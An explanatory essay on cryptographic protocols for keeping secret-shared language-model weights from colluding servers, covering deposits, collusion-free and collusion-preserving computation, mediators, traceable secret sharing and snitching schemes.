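A deposit lets the designer choose the penalty. With the utilities above and ε = 1/2, a caught cheater's utility must be below −8, so a deposit worth more than 8 would deter cheating by message.

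The rules for taking a party's deposit closely follow Asharov and Orlandi's definition. If an honest party reports cheating, at least one corrupt party must lose its deposit, except with negligible probability. An honest party must almost never lose money. When servers 1 and 2 pool their shares, nobody has anything to report, so the contract returns both deposits and the servers keep the weights.

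Contracts work well when misconduct is visible. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, which treats share holders as profit-seekers and proposes an escrow service to influence them, describes Randao, a system in which participants generate random numbers together. Anyone who fails to submit a valid secret loses their deposit. A contract can check whether a submission has arrived, but not whether somebody has privately copied a share.

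An owner could instead agree with the servers to let a human arbitrator decide what happens to the deposits, using evidence from outside the protocol. This would at least ensure that a guilty server could pay. But with a 1% chance of exposure, each server would have to deposit more than 900 for honest work worth 1 to it.

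## Collusion-free protocols and the attempt to stop parties communicating

Penalties don't deter pooling if nobody can detect it. An owner might instead try to prevent pooling by stopping the servers from communicating with each other. Most security definitions don't account for this option, because they give one adversary the views of all corrupt parties. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) dropped that assumption and looked for protocols that keep dishonest parties as isolated as possible.

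Their main example was poker. Two players who tell each other their cards have a large advantage over the rest, even if they never make an illegal move. An ordinary MPC protocol can replace the dealer, but it doesn't stop two players from sharing their cards. In 1985, Claude Crépeau found ways to limit the advantage of colluding and asked whether a protocol could eliminate it.

Lepinski and colleagues started by changing the ideal model. The trusted party still deals the cards, but each player sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and can communicate only with the trusted party. Players can still signal through their moves, since everyone hears the bets. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players can coordinate no better when running it than they could in this ideal model.

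### Hidden messages in random numbers

Parties can communicate even when every outside channel is blocked, by hiding messages inside the protocol's own messages. Suppose a protocol tells server 2 to announce a random 64-bit number. Server 2 can instead announce 64 bits of its share, encrypted with a key that it agreed on with server 1 beforehand. The encrypted bits look as random as the number they replace. In PUMA, the piece of a weight that server 1 is missing is 64 bits long, so one such announcement would reveal a weight to server 1.

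A server can also hide information when it can't choose its message directly. If it has to encrypt something, it can try different random numbers until the last bit of the ciphertext is the one it wants to send. This takes two attempts on average for one hidden bit and 256 for eight.

Lepinski and colleagues point to two earlier results that seem to make the problem hopeless. Nobody can detect hidden messages once the visible ones contain enough randomness, and every secure protocol needs a lot of it, even for simple encryption. They therefore gave up on detecting hidden messages and tried to make them impossible to send.

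A private channel between two players would defeat this, since they could send anything over it unnoticed. All players therefore broadcast every message in the critical part of the protocol. If an honest player hears anything the protocol doesn't call for, that player stops the game.

### Sealed envelopes before the game

The solution is to use up all the randomness before anyone has a secret worth sharing. The protocol has two phases.

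1. Before the deal, the players jointly generate all the random numbers and keys that they will need, and commit to them. They can hide messages in this phase, but they don't have any cards yet, and they could have talked before the game anyway.
2. During the game, each player computes every message from its moves and the numbers it has committed to. Once a player has chosen a move, there is only one message that the others will accept.

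Each player must also prove that its message is correct. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs contain random numbers, which would bring back the hidden channel, so Lepinski and colleagues use a kind with exactly one valid proof for each statement. The prover needs a secret key to produce it.

This key must stay secret even from an accomplice, because anyone who has it can read the prover's secrets out of the proofs. If player 1 generated its own key, it could tell player 2 the key in advance. So at the end of the first phase, each player writes a random number for every other player, seals each number in an envelope, and puts the envelopes on the table. Nobody opens an envelope until all of them are there. Player 1's key depends on the numbers it receives, and at least one of them comes from an honest player, so player 2 can't know the key.

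Lepinski and colleagues use a card game to prove that some physical device like this is necessary. The dealer privately shows player 1 three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Player 1 then publicly guesses the colour of the first card, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. If the players are in cages and player 1 always guesses correctly, its guess reveals nothing about the second card, so player 2 is right only half the time.

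Suppose the players replace the dealer with a protocol that uses only broadcasts. Players 1 and 2 agree beforehand on all the random numbers either of them will use. They hear the same broadcasts, so player 2 can work out everything player 1 can, including the colour of the second card. Both players guess correctly every time, which they could never do from their cages.

The positive result covers games with a fixed number of steps and moves that everyone can see. In a game that can go on forever, player 1 can use its moves to tell player 2 everything that was in its envelopes, one bit per round. A language-model service has private prompts and no fixed end, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. The result also doesn't deal with physical signals, so players can still cough, wink or vary the time they take to send a message.

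### Sending everything through a mediator

In 2008, Joël Alwen, abhi shelat and Ivan Visconti proposed a model without envelopes. Each party can communicate only with a mediator, which removes hidden messages by adding its own randomness to everything it passes on. Their protocols covered only commitments and zero-knowledge proofs between two parties. In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, a year later, Alwen, Katz and colleagues extended the approach to any computation by any number of parties.

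They start with an ordinary secure protocol in which the parties broadcast their messages, and replace each broadcast as follows.

1. The sender and the mediator compute the message together, using a two-party MPC protocol. Only the mediator learns the message.
2. The mediator sends each of the other parties a separate commitment to the message, using new random numbers each time.

At the end, the mediator runs another two-party computation with each party to give that party its output. A server cannot pass part of its share to an accomplice by hiding it in a message, because the accomplice receives only a commitment whose randomness the mediator chose.

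Parties might also signal by dropping out. In a protocol with 1,024 rounds, a party can convey about ten bits by choosing when to stop. Alwen, shelat and Visconti allowed this in their definition and conjectured that it was unavoidable. In the 2009 protocol, the mediator replaces the missing message with a dummy and continues. The other parties learn only at the end that somebody dropped out, and they never learn who or when, so the signal is a single bit.

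A dishonest mediator can carry messages between corrupt parties, so the protocol is collusion-free only if the mediator is honest. But even a dishonest mediator can't break the ordinary security of the computation. The parties sign their messages inside the two-party computations, which prevents the mediator from altering them.

Alwen and colleagues describe a real auction that resembled their model. The Maccabi Health Fund, a large Israeli health insurer, invited several insurance companies to bid at its offices. The staff searched each bidder for phones and put the bidders in separate rooms. An auctioneer, whose job a server could have done, walked from room to room with the latest results.

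### Ordinary networks

The servers in PUMA and SPDZ have direct links to each other. On such a point-to-point network, collusion-free protocols are impossible except for functions that already let the parties communicate. To see why, suppose server 1 is given a random bit and server 2 is asked to name it. In the real run, server 1 sends the bit over their link, so server 2 is always right. In the ideal model, server 2 receives nothing from server 1 and is right half the time. A test that checks server 2's answer therefore accepts every real run but only half of the ideal ones, however long the cryptographic keys are.

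Removing the direct links and using only broadcasts doesn't help if the messages contain any randomness. Alwen and colleagues note that this follows from the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all of cryptography depends on such functions.

*Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) proves that a communication system must have three properties to support collusion-free protocols for every reasonable function. It must isolate the parties from each other, generate its own randomness, and be programmable, meaning that its behaviour depends on a setting that the protocol's designer can choose. A mediator has all three properties, but point-to-point networks and broadcast channels don't.

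They also strengthened the definition, because collusion-free protocols can fail when the parties have even a small amount of outside contact. Suppose the mediator lets party 1 deposit a 256-bit message in return for a random 128-bit code, and gives the message to anyone who sends it the code. If the parties have no other contact, party 2 can't guess the code, so the protocol is still collusion-free. But if party 1 can pass party 2 just 128 bits by some other route, it can send the code, and party 2 can then collect the 256-bit message.

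The definition of a collusion-preserving protocol gives each corrupt party its own adversary. It also adds an environment, an outside program that chooses the inputs, sees the results and can carry messages between the adversaries. If the environment carries c bits between them, the protocol must not let them exchange more than c bits, beyond what the function itself allows.

This guarantee limits only the ways to collude that the protocol itself adds. Two servers that can already exchange their shares over a private connection can still do so after the owner installs a collusion-preserving protocol.

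Mediators and envelopes are hard to arrange in practice. *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) replaces them with trusted hardware tokens and a broadcast channel that shows who sent each message. A hardware token is a small device that runs a fixed program and keeps its contents secret from the person holding it. The protocol is collusion-preserving as long as nobody drops out. If somebody does, the computation still has ordinary security and the honest parties agree on who it was, so the paper adds a penalty that makes dropping out unprofitable.

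### Share holders who meet after the run

Isolation has to end at some point. Lepinski and colleagues acknowledge that players "do not live in Faraday cages forever", and their definition covers players who compare notes after the game. It requires an efficient function f that can reproduce the players' combined views from whatever they wrote down separately in their cages:

f(notes of ideal player 1, notes of ideal player 2) ≈ (view of real player 1, view of real player 2).

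The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two sides. So players who meet after a real game can learn only what they could have learned by meeting after an ideal one.

Suppose servers 1 and 2 hold the Shamir shares 59 and 76 of the weight 42 and meet after the run. As with covert security, the definition permits this if the shares are the servers' own inputs, because the servers in the ideal model then have the same shares.

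If the weights are the owner's input, the ideal servers have no shares. f cannot compute 42 from their notes, but it can from the real views, which contain both 59 and 76. The protocol therefore fails the definition, even if the servers are perfectly isolated throughout the run, because their views already contain the shares.

The same difficulty appears in collusion-preserving computation. Laud and Pankova observe in *Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties* that the environment eventually receives every adversary's view. If each share holder has an adversary, the environment gets all the shares and can reconstruct the secret, which rules out threshold secret sharing as a building block.

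Laud and Pankova wanted to use secret sharing for a different problem, in which an attacker may trick one honest company into receiving another's private data, which it then has to remove from its systems. They model this by treating every honest party as a separate adversary that only watches. Their weaker definition lets the environment see the view of just one coalition, up to a fixed size, and assumes that the others never combine theirs. This definition makes secret sharing possible again by assuming that nobody pools enough shares to recover the secret.

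Isolation during the run does help against false shares. In *Robust Secret Sharing Schemes Against Local Adversaries*, Bishop and Pastro consider dishonest share holders who can't talk between receiving their shares and handing them in, but can meet before and afterwards. Each share carries a tag made with the same key. The dealer hides this key in a table of bits and gives each holder one row. To build the table, the dealer encodes each 0 in the key as a column of random bits and each 1 as a column of identical bits. A single row looks random, so an isolated holder can't learn the key needed to forge a tag. The reconstruction procedure can recover the key from several honest rows together and use it to check the tags.

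This makes the shares smaller than in earlier schemes, which needed many keys to withstand holders who could talk at any time. But dishonest holders can still combine their shares when they meet, so the secret is safe only if there are too few of them to reconstruct it.

### Keeping part of each share with the mediator

A mediator can protect the weights after the run if it holds something that the servers need. In the 2012 protocol, the mediator runs an ordinary MPC protocol on the parties' behalf and splits each party's working data between that party and itself, so that neither part reveals anything alone. Alwen and colleagues did this so that a dishonest mediator couldn't read or change the data, but an owner could use the same idea to protect her shares.

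Suppose she splits server 1's share, 59, into 20 for the server and 39 for the mediator, and server 2's share, 76, into 50 for the server and 26 for the mediator. Doubling server 1's share and subtracting server 2's gives the weight. Applying the same rule to the servers' parts and to the mediator's parts gives two numbers that add up to the weight.

| | Full share | Server's part | Mediator's part |
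|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 59 | 20 | 39 |
| Server 2 | 76 | 50 | 26 |
| Twice the first minus the second, modulo 97 | 42 | 87 | 52 |

The servers can pool their shares to get 87, but they need the mediator's 52 to get 87 + 52 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. Without it, every weight is still possible. The mediator is now another share holder, and every successful coalition must include it. If it joins the servers, they can recover the weights, again without leaving a trace in the protocol messages.

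The envelope protocol avoids the problem if the owner takes part as a player, because she then keeps one of the shares, as she could in SPDZ. She also has to help compute every answer.

An owner who wants to hand over all the shares and leave would have to keep the servers isolated for as long as they hold the shares. For a model in service, that could mean cutting off whole data centres from everything except the mediator for months, then watching the operators erase their shares before they go home.

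### Secret sharing with snitching

Dziembowski and colleagues let share holders communicate but try to make them fear each other. They lock the secret behind puzzles based on a hash function H, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. One version of the scheme needs all n holders.

1. Each holder picks a long random number, and the dealer picks a short one, Y. The holders' numbers combine into a single number X, which nobody knows.
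2. The dealer and the holders use MPC to compute the fingerprint Z = H(X, Y), and give Z to a judge.
3. To recover the secret, somebody collects the holders' numbers, computes X and tries every possible Y until the fingerprint matches. The Y values from all the puzzles give the key to the secret.

Whoever does the search knows X. An honest holder would never have revealed its number early, so knowing X proves that the holders colluded. The searcher can send X and Y to the judge, who checks them against Z and fines another holder. Even the dealer can't frame an honest holder, because she doesn't know X.

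The colluders could avoid creating this proof by doing the search under MPC, so that none of them sees X. Dziembowski and colleagues assume this would take too long, since hashing is much slower under MPC than on one machine. If colluders can compute about 1.1 billion hashes under MPC, the scheme with 128 puzzles makes recovery take about 8.6 billion hashes on average, while setting up the puzzles takes only 128 under MPC. If MPC becomes faster, the dealer has to make the puzzles harder, which also makes legitimate recovery slower.

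The scheme also depends on a colluder who betrays the rest. An honest holder never has proof, because getting it means taking part in the illegal recovery. If the colluders let one loyal member do the whole search, the others have nothing to show the judge. If a single organisation controls t holders, it can do the search without involving anyone who might report it.

Rewards can make betrayal more likely. The judge might give the informer part of the others' deposits, much as in Gong and colleagues' scheme. An informer loses little by reporting, since it has already learned the secret. But the colluders could sign their own contract that fines anyone who reports, and the reward would then have to exceed that fine.

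In 2025, Bormet and colleagues strengthened the scheme to cover colluders who use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract. Their version also no longer requires honest parties to compute hashes under MPC. Traceable secret sharing identifies colluders by querying the reconstruction program they have built. Boneh, Partap and Rotem presented it in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), and Goyal, Jain and Partap returned to it in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (2025), a EUROCRYPT 2026 paper.

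Snitching is hard to apply to a secret-shared model, because the servers have to compute with their shares. The holders' numbers in a snitching scheme don't sum to the secret as PUMA's pieces do, and Dziembowski and colleagues don't describe any way to compute with them. The servers would first have to solve the puzzles, which would reveal the weights. If the owner also gave the servers ordinary shares to compute with, they could pool those shares without leaving proof.

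The scheme is better suited to secrets that will become public anyway, such as sealed bids in an auction. Once the holders have legitimately recovered the secret, knowing X no longer proves anything. Dziembowski and colleagues leave it to future work to apply their ideas to private information retrieval. In private information retrieval, a client looks up a database entry without the servers learning which one, which is a far simpler task than running a language model.
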